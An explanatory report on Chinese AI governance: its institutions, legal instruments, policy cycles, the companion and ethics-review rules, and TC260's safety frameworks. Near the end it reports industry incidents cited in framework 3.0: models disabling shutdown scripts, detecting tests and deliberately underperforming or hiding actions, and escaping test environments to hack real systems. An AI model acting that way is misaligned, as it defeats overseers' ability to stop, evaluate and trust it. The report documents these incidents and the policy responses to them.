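# AI governance and safety advocacy in China: who takes part, how they gain influence and what they disagree about

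## Background: the party-state, its kinds of rules and the word for safety

AI governance in China covers the laws, rules, standards and informal pressures that the Communist Party and the government use to steer artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates there want that system to give more weight to the dangers of advanced AI. Most are scientists, legal scholars and officials, and a few work for independent organisations. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022 and chatbots in 2023, ahead of most countries. By August 2026 it had nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to a vice minister cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). It still has no national AI law. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, promised faster work on one, according to Caixin's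 *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

### Party and state

Two hierarchies govern China, the Communist Party's and the state's, and the party's outranks the state's at every level. Writers on China call the two together the party-state. Xi Jinping heads both, as general secretary of the party and president of the country. Below him in the party are the Politburo, a group of about twenty senior leaders, and the much larger Central Committee, which meets in a "plenum" once or twice a year. Plenums set the direction for the whole government, as Kwan Yee Ng explains in the talk *AI Policy in China*. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance.

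In July 2024 a party plenum called for an oversight system to ensure the safety of AI, which Ng saw as one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan (2025) write that months then passed without clear signs of a safety institution connected to the government. A party decision of this kind carries great authority but gives few details, which the ministries have to work out.

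On the state side, the State Council is the cabinet, and the ministries answer to it. Some offices belong to both the state and the party. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and generative AI, is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. The National People's Congress is the legislature. It meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws in between. Article 3 of the Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all lawmaking under party leadership. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three meetings, or two if everyone broadly agrees, and the public usually gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft. The president then signs the law, which NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, treats as a formality because the president has no veto.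 Even an AI law with strong backing would therefore normally need several months between its first reading and adoption.

The Standing Committee's session of 6 November 2026 is a fair example of how the parts of the party-state fit together. According to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026), members passed a batch of laws, removed the minister of industry and information technology, and approved the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body China had proposed the year before. Xi signed the laws. After the closing meeting, the committee held a lecture on studying the party's latest plenum.

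### From national law to company pledge

Chinese authorities have at least seven kinds of instrument for steering AI, and much of the domestic argument is about which one to use. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* ranks laws below only the constitution, followed by administrative regulations and then the rules of single ministries. Standards, frameworks and pledges come after these, each with less formal force than the one before.

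| Instrument | Who issues it | Formal force | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding | Network data security regulation (in force 2025), with a clause on training data for generative AI |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
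| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding | Labelling methods for AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Framework | A standards committee | None | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025 and 2026) |
| Industry pledge | Companies | None | Safety commitments by leading developers (around the start of 2025) |

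National laws contain little about AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the new article in the Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal that places no new binding obligations on developers. Most of the requirements for AI are in departmental rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media), generative AI, labelling, ethics governance and human-like AI services among the subjects that the current framework covers. English writers often call these rules "regulations", which matters only when a reader needs to know whether the State Council or a ministry issued them.

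The 2023 measures on generative AI show how much a ministry-level rule can do. Under them, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports that the application includes a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025 the CAC had registered 748 services.

Registration also gives force to documents that are not binding in themselves. Ng explains that the self-assessment largely followed a technical document issued in February 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. That document later became the recommended standard in the table. A company may in principle ignore a recommended standard, but it cannot skip registration. Ng adds that if regulators came to worry about AI that helps people build biological weapons, they could ask for tests of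 that ability in the same self-assessment without waiting for a new law.

TC260's framework ranks lower and is non-binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds a bureaucratic reason for the framework: the CAC was in no hurry to issue more hard law after the generative AI rules, and annual updates to the framework helped it keep its influence. The pledge is weaker still. Singer and Sheehan count sixteen signatory companies and find their promises much like those made by companies from around the world at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

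### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", in the sense of preventing accidents and harm, and "security", in the sense of protection against enemies and threats to the state. Translators have to choose, and often the Chinese gives them no help. In Caixin's report from November 2026, the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promises 安全标准, *anquan* standards, for AI. The promise goes into English equally well as:

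- "establish safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's whole life cycle"
- "establish security standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's whole life cycle"

The first version will make an English reader think of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and the second of hackers, leaked data and state secrets. Wang did not have to choose between these meanings and may well have meant both.

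The names of institutions and documents are also translated inconsistently, sometimes with "safety" and sometimes with "security". China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in English. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that its English website nevertheless referred to dialogue with "AI security research institutions". TC260's "Basic Security Requirements" and "AI Safety Governance Framework" use the same word in their Chinese titles. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, translated the word as "safety/security" in the title of a report from a government think tank.

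The official category of *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the ambiguity is more than a translation problem. Ng notes that party study materials on the 2024 plenum class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. According to Singer and Sheehan, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about 2023. *Anquan* is also used to argue for less regulation, as in an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled with a phrase common in party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". An official call for more *anquan* is therefore weak evidence that anyone in government fears rogue AI, unless its details point to that risk.

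People who do fear it worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their most extreme worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify, complicate the problem because no regulator can recall them after release. This matters more in China than elsewhere because Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, while US companies keep even their older ones closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*.

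Such ideas reach the government largely through policy entrepreneurs, people who use expertise and connections to put an idea on the official agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes CnAISDA to an internationally connected group of them, who wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit Chinese politics.

### Control and growth, 2017 to 2026

The room such people get has varied a good deal, and Singer and Sheehan argue that it follows a cycle. When China's leaders think the country is behind in technology, they use technology to drive growth and regulate it lightly. When they feel strong, they reassert control. A weak economy also favors light regulation, because it cannot absorb a crackdown the way a booming one can. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

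Their "Go-Go Era" begins with the State Council's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The economy was growing at about 6.5% a year, and Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology led, provinces competed by offering subsidies, and the CAC had only a marginal role. Towards the end of the era, party officials began to worry that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes could weaken the party's control over information.

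The "Crackdown Era" lasted from 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, economic growth rebounded to 8.4% in 2021, and many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States in key areas of AI. Regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The CAC took over as the main AI regulator, with rules on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and deep synthesis (January 2023). Some provisions, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce, but the rules created the algorithm registry that later regulations built on.

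Two shocks in late 2022 ended that confidence, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. China's economy grew by 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. Singer and Sheehan call the next two years the "Catch-Up Era", and their best evidence is the generative AI rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which nobody could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was milder. The NDRC signed it second, right after the CAC, and the order of signatures indicates rank. Plans for a national AI law were delayed. Meanwhile, China sent representatives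 to the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and TC260 published the first version of its risk framework in 2024.

The "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. This time confidence recovered but the economy did not, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. The state both tightened control over AI and promoted its use. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's would-be investors, some of its staff reportedly gave up their passports, and in March regulators adopted rules for labelling AI-generated content. In August the State Council published its "AI+" plan, with a target of 90% adoption of AI applications across large parts of the economy within five years, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported.

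Singer and Sheehan's study appeared in July 2025, so 2026 is a test of it. These are the main events since then.

- March: the government issued its 15th Five-Year Plan, which orients policy through 2030, the subject of DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).
- May: the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
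- July: Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted, and 29 countries signed up there as founders of WAICO, by the count in Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.
- September: TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework. Xi and President Trump agreed in Washington on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, though neither side agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) stresses in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.
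- October: two ministries proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies. The draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, and the commerce ministry gave keeping AI "under human control" as one of its aims, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.
- November: the NDRC promised again to speed up the AI law, and the Standing Committee approved the WAICO agreement.

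Late 2026 most resembles the Crossroads Era, with policy now shifting towards control. Officials are confident in Chinese AI. At a press conference in July, the NDRC's spokesman praised the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot and promised faster progress on the AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Economic growth is modest, at 4.5% in the third quarter, yet China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified during the year. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also describes tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases. Another government office blocked a foreign takeover of the AI agent company Manus. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets this as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically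 sensitive.

Still, this is not a repeat of 2021. The "AI+" target stands, and the final rule on AI companions, though it bans virtual partners for minors, is softer overall than its draft, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The year also doesn't fit Singer and Sheehan's theory neatly, because they expected a stronger economy to make room for more control, and control grew without one. Perhaps confidence matters more than growth. But rivalry with the United States explains the export limits and the Manus decision at least as well, since both concern foreigners' access to Chinese technology. Singer and Sheehan did allow that geopolitical tension could shift the balance. Four eras in eight years is also a short series for inferring a cycle.

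Outsiders often treat China as one actor because the party claims leadership over every institution and official documents share one vocabulary. They can therefore mistake a single plan for the will of the whole country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American fears of losing an AI race took hold in this way in 2017, when US defence and technology circles read the State Council's new AI plan.

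## Leaders, ministries and security agencies that decide AI policy

China's top leaders shape AI rules through speeches and meetings but seldom write the rules themselves. Officials study the leaders' wording, and ministries then write rules that fit it, usually with their own interests in mind. Since early 2025 the leaders have talked about the dangers of AI more often and in more detail, but they have not asked Chinese developers to slow down.

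### Signals from the top

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission and is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he compared AI safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, saying that a driver who cannot rely on them cannot "step on the accelerator with confidence" (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

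Ding also called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a threat that is very likely but neglected. Concordia AI considered this somewhat significant because top officials seldom use the term for a specific risk, and their use of it in finance has tended to accompany real government action. Most of Ding's requests concerned other countries. He wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and a share of AI's benefits for poorer states. His only promise for China was that it would not join in reckless competition.

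Within six weeks of Ding's speech, the state had included AI in its disaster planning. On 25 February the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with one that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo session on public safety that grouped AI with food safety and natural disasters. Both steps carried out the party plenum's decision of July 2024, so Ding's speech probably did not cause them.

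The Politburo then held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. At these sessions, members hear an expert lecture and Xi gives a speech. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Xi asked for better basic research, self-reliance in chips and software, and wide use of AI in industry, and promised tax incentives and government procurement to support them. On safety, he called for faster lawmaking and for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI considers this one of the most specific passages on safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. It was also the first time the government had spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

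It is less clear whether the leaders had frontier AI in mind. The official summary did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision and had rarely discussed large models in public.

Xi's speech led to more concrete policy on development than on safety. Within four months, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with numerical targets for adoption. On the three safety systems he called for, TC260 published technical guidelines in September on how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents, and the legislature added the largely symbolic AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI points out that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

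Fifteen months later Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference. In Xinhua's version, *Full text* (2026), he again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in almost the same words, presumably because he thought the work was unfinished. This time he also spoke directly about control, saying that AI had to be "always under human control" and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the same passage on security he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, almost certainly a reference to American export restrictions.

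Analysts disagree about how much to read into the speech. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) takes it as evidence that Beijing ranks stability ahead of near-term gains and would rather spend a decade developing AI well than rush to build the most advanced model. Lee is more sceptical and asks whose control Xi means by "human control". The question is fair, because scientists who fear runaway AI and censors who fear what people will write with it can both endorse the phrase.

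More government action followed the speech than in 2025, and more of it concerned frontier AI. Concordia AI reported that in early September the regulator flagged loss of control and the risks that AI creates in biology. TC260 released its new framework the same month, and the proposed export limits came out in October. Only a week after the speech, Trivium China reported that the commerce ministry was already consulting AI and chip companies about the limits, so the speech was not the only reason for them.

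In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might come to pursue aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slower development.

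### Six agencies and their powers

Six central bodies do much of the work of turning such signals into policy.

| Body | Main job | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content for party and state | Registration of algorithms and generative AI services, security assessments, content and labelling rules |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Foreign intelligence, counter-intelligence and political security | Warnings and advice; no routine approval of AI products |
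| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | Joint author of rules with the CAC |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes and regulates the technology industry | Industry standards, ethics review, a leading role in AI+ |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy | A leading role in AI+, investment, joint author of rules with the CAC |
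| Ministry of Science and Technology | Supports and steers research | Research policy and joint rules on research ethics |

The CAC has the most to gain from control. Its officials are responsible for what people read and watch online, so they would be blamed if a chatbot insulted the leadership but get little credit if Alibaba did well. Registration also gives them regular leverage over companies. The MSS has similar reasons to stress danger, since a larger threat justifies a larger role for it. But it does not decide which AI products may reach the market, so it has to work through other agencies.

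The NDRC and MIIT prioritize growth because the NDRC has to deliver economic plans and MIIT's standing depends on the industry it oversees. The Ministry of Science and Technology has lost influence relative to the others since 2017. The police's interests are harder to classify, because deepfake fraud adds to their work but AI also gives them better tools for surveillance and investigation.

The number of ministries involved reflects a change in how China's leaders see AI. An expert told China Media Project in 2024 that leaders had stopped seeing AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, and had come to see it as a question of national power. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, the NDRC, MIIT and the CAC each published an international plan, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AI Under Heaven—01*. The NDRC's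 plan was about helping other countries build AI capacity, MIIT's was about ethics, and the CAC's was about trustworthy AI agents.

### The AI+ targets

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 is the best evidence of what the growth ministries have to deliver. It aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The translator Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists the plan's six fields as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The plan covers uses as different as farming, intelligent cars and elderly care.

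These are targets for using AI, and an official can meet them without anyone in China having the world's best model. A ministry that has to get AI into factories and hospitals would lose little if one very large model were delayed, but a great deal if a rule made ordinary chatbots expensive to offer. So in theory, China's growth ministries could accept limits on frontier development more easily than the content rules they already have. They also have a reason to want AI that customers trust.

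None of them has publicly proposed such limits, though. In July 2026 the NDRC's spokesman praised trillion-parameter models, which suggests that planners value frontier models too.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI in a magazine belonging to the CAC. In April 2025 he had given the subject one paragraph in a *Qiushi* essay on national security, where AI was the only technology he named. Now he set out six kinds of risk, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises roughly as follows:

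1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, which endangers critical infrastructure.
3. **Espionage and data leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies collect sensitive data with AI, and careless Chinese users type it into foreign AI products.
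4. **Technology restrictions.** Other countries block access to advanced technology and equipment.
5. **Weak governance.** AI is developing faster than laws and ethical standards.
6. **Warfare.** Algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective strikes are.

Chen started with threats to the party's rule, which suggests that he gave them priority. Lee highlights his warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Chen called the danger a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) led with the same point.

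Some coverage connected the essay with fears of runaway AI. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) cites Chen's call for more security as part of China's preparation for AI that escapes human oversight. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the US company Anthropic warn about. That may be true of TC260, but there is little sign that it is true of Chen, since neither China Daily nor Lee mentions loss of control in their summaries of his six risks. If he discussed it, he did not make it prominent. His second risk comes closest to the concerns of Western AI safety researchers, but it is about people with powerful tools, including "some countries and organizations". ChinaTechNews adds that Chinese authorities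 are wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos for this reason.

Chen proposed stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and faster progress on specific laws. He also wanted more research on chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He did not propose slowing AI development, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes that Beijing was rejecting American appeals to do so at the time.

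### Control against speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US organisation concerned with technological competition, argues in the essay that Americans misread the Chinese debate. In the United States, people weigh safety against speed when they argue about how fast AI companies should build more capable models that nobody can fully test. In China, Lee contends, the main tension is between control and speed. Party leaders want AI to spread fast, but they worry that it will weaken their command over information, data and social order. Lee puts the MSS and the CAC on the side of control and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. A smaller group that worries about frontier AI, with links to the Ministry of Science and Technology, has much less power than either side.

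This explains Chen's list, and why Chinese developers have more to fear if a model gives a politically offensive answer than if it has a dangerous capability. Lee admits that the map is imperfect, and the exceptions are substantial.

The rules that make companies label AI-generated text, images and video are a clear case of information control, and MIIT issued them jointly with the CAC. The joint signature could mean that MIIT agreed with the rules or that it wanted a say in how much they would cost companies, and the signature alone doesn't show which. The softening of the 2023 generative AI measures, which the NDRC co-signed, lends some support to the second explanation.

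The CAC's work on AI extends beyond censorship. It supervises TC260, whose safety framework covers dangers that have little to do with political speech. The Carnegie Endowment found that leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, helped with version 2.0 of the framework. Their involvement suggests that the CAC is interested in how models fail as well as in online opinion. As Geopolitechs has argued, the CAC also gains influence from this work, so its motives may be mixed.

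The security agencies also stand to benefit from adoption. Under "governance", the AI+ plan promotes AI for public safety, law enforcement and the management of cyberspace, so the police and the CAC are among the intended users. Chinese security officials see falling behind in AI as a security risk. Chen, for example, complains about foreign restrictions and calls for research on chips, as an industry minister might.

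The ministries that promote economic growth have also moved towards safety. In March 2025 the NDRC's annual report mentioned for the first time building safety and ethics into AI research. By then MIIT had set up its own AI standards committee, which has a safety working group, although TC260 was already drafting AI safety standards. This overlap looks at least partly like a contest between government bodies for authority over AI safety.

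So Lee's division is a good description of what officials in each body get rewarded for, but it is less useful for predicting which side a ministry will take on a particular rule.

### The rule on AI companions, from draft to enforcement

The measures on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services" show how these interests combine. They apply to AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative. A draft appeared in December 2025. The CAC and four other agencies, including the NDRC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI compared the two versions.

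| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All "human-like" AI | Only services with "continuous emotional interaction"; tutoring bots and productivity assistants are exempt |
| User at risk of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The company must intervene, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Uses the state encourages | Cultural transmission and elderly care | Also childcare and support for special populations |
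| Protection for minors | A single "minor mode" | Several modes for different age groups |
| Users under 14 | No specific rule on parental consent | Parental consent |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | No outright ban | Complete ban |

The duty to have a person take over conversations was the hardest for industry. A company would have needed staff who could step in at any hour, on services with millions of users, and software that could reliably tell them when to do so. Concordia AI had expected the government to drop requirements that companies could not meet at scale, and it did. The narrower scope helped a larger group of companies, because under the draft an ordinary homework helper with a friendly manner might have counted as a companion. The title of the second chapter also changed from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation".

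The rules for minors, by contrast, became stricter. Besides the provisions in the table, the final version prohibits content that could lead children to copy unsafe behaviour, feel extreme emotions or develop bad habits. These rules probably survived because no ministry gains by defending virtual romantic partners for children, and the cost falls on a fairly small part of the AI business.

The industry came out of the process well on paper, but the rule still had a large effect in practice. A platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must now submit a security assessment to its local CAC office. According to ASPI, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create their own characters before the deadline. ByteDance's platform alone had more than 8 million such characters by May 2024. The CAC's Shanghai office closed 14,000 more of these chatbots.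 ASPI does not give the companies' reasons, but the timing makes the new rule the most likely one. The feature was a side business, and keeping it would have meant taking a large risk by answering for millions of characters written by users.

The result suits the CAC, which can supervise a few large platforms and the characters they design far more easily than millions of amateur authors. ASPI also sees a political purpose, because the measures ban content that endangers national security, and Chinese regulators can apply a term like "unsafe behaviours" to support for independent journalism or civil society. ASPI gives no example of the CAC using the companion measures this way, and most of the bans it lists, such as those on romanticising suicide and on posing as a doctor, would have support in many countries. One rule can serve both purposes, and this one could be mistaken for only a concession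 to industry or only a crackdown, depending on whether someone knew about the text or the closures.

### MIIT and the ethics review measures

MIIT and nine other bodies issued rules on ethics review for AI eight days before the companion measures came out. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before work goes ahead. An institution may hand the review to an outside service centre, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts.

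Here the final version was stricter than the draft. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", which would have given almost any reluctant company an excuse. The ministries removed that phrase and also barred a service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project. A growth ministry is therefore listed first on a rule that adds a step before research can start, contrary to what Lee's division suggests.

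MIIT gains from ethics review because the review starts with the research itself, much earlier than the CAC's registration system, which starts when a company wants to offer a service to the public. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both under MIIT, plan to write the supporting standards. CAICT may also open a review centre, in which case MIIT's institutes could both write the criteria for a good review and carry out reviews.

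How much this improves safety will depend on details still missing from the standards, including how to assess risk and what skills reviewers need. The committees also belong to the institutions whose projects they judge. A university board with years of experience reviewing medical trials may handle this well, but a start-up's committee seems less likely to stop the company's main model.

### Local governments and the military

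Provinces and cities carry out most of these policies, and their officials have good reasons to favour speed. Lee notes that they want to build computing infrastructure and show that people are using AI. A national adoption target makes both more attractive, since a new data centre or an AI service counter in a government office is easier to show a superior than an accident that was prevented. Lee offers no figures, so it is hard to tell how strongly this pushes local officials to overlook risks.

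Local authorities in the same places also enforce the rules. Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference and the headquarters of WAICO, and Xi visited a centre for large-model companies there four days after the April 2025 study session. The city's CAC office also closed those 14,000 chatbots. Local governments can also pursue AI policy abroad. ASPI describes a centre in Malaysia, run by a Chinese provincial government and a local company, that promotes Chinese AI products and standards in Southeast Asia.

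The People's Liberation Army gives little public sign of wanting restraint. Military writers began to discuss "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, more than a decade ago, and the 2019 defence white paper made it a formal objective. Chinese diplomats are more cautious. At the United Nations they have urged care with military AI to prevent miscalculation and arms races, according to ChinaTechNews. After Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Public doctrine is a poor guide to what commanders say in private, so the army may be more cautious than it appears to outsiders.

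## Safety standards and official testing

Most of the technical detail in China's AI rules comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but the CAC guides its work on AI, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places it under the CAC.

Many other organisations take part in the drafting. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the security of AI applications names 22 of them. Six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud business. Two are state banks, and most of the rest are institutes attached to government bodies, including those for health, education, transport and emergency management. Companies therefore help to write requirements that regulators may later apply to them. This probably makes the standards more workable,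 since engineers can point out a test that no product could pass. It also gives companies an early chance to weaken requirements that would be expensive to meet.

### How a risk becomes a requirement

TC260 may name a risk years before any company has to act on it. There are usually five steps in between, and the process can stall at any of them.

1. Experts include the risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024.
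2. TC260 plans which standards it will need. It published its first plan of this kind, as a draft, in January 2025.
3. Institutes and companies write a practice guide or a draft standard, and TC260 asks for comments.
4. TC260 completes the standard, which is usually a recommended one.
5. A ministry gives the standard force by citing it in a rule, making it mandatory or checking it when companies register a service.

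Labelling of AI-generated content went through all five steps in about a year. Version 1.0 of the framework came out in September 2024 and the plan followed four months later. By October 2025, Sheehan and Singer reported that labelling standards had taken effect. But labelling also serves information control, so it had a powerful sponsor in the CAC.

Frontier risks have been slower to enter the standards. Ng points out that the first draft of the generative AI standard, in May 2024, did not specify long-term risks, whereas the framework that followed in September covered them at length. They were easier to include in the framework because it is not binding.

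Companies that expect an inspection still have some reason to read version 3.0 of the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### Three versions of the framework

Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use, according to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024). Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on employment and ethics. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for building, deploying, running and using AI systems. The third version gives much more attention to AI agents, which are systems that carry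 out tasks on their own, such as operating software or sending messages.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main additions | First official catalogue of AI risks | Derivative risks; a system for grading risks | Separate sections on agents and robots |
| Loss of control | AI might try to seize control from people | Preventing it becomes a governance principle | The principle mentions runaway agents; the preface warns of self-accelerating AI |
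| Biological and other weapons | AI could give malicious users access to dangerous knowledge | More detail, including terrorists' use of AI to retrieve such knowledge | A general call to study shared norms for catastrophic risks |
| Abuse of open models | No detailed discussion | Criminals can more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
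| Countermeasures | General principles and measures | Emergency shutdown; removal of weapons data from training | Tests by companies, outside testers and regulators; a risk framework for agents |

The main change in version 2.0 was the new principle on loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., 2025) notes that the text also calls for more consensus on tackling this risk together. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the shift a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. Experts who explain a government document in public usually have reasons to praise it, but these two chose to highlight this part when they could have praised others.

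The countermeasures in version 2.0 are uneven. TC260 says developers should exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training to keep AI from helping people build weapons. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations to guard against loss of control. For open models, it proposes only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, a measure Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

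A year later, a simple off switch looked less reliable, partly because of evidence TC260 itself had published. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents reported by the industry. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems to improve their scores. The 2024 version of the framework had treated AI that resists human control as a possible future risk.

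The preface to version 3.0 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what people can foresee and control. But TC260 asks only for "attention and vigilance", and its first priority in the same document is to promote AI innovation.

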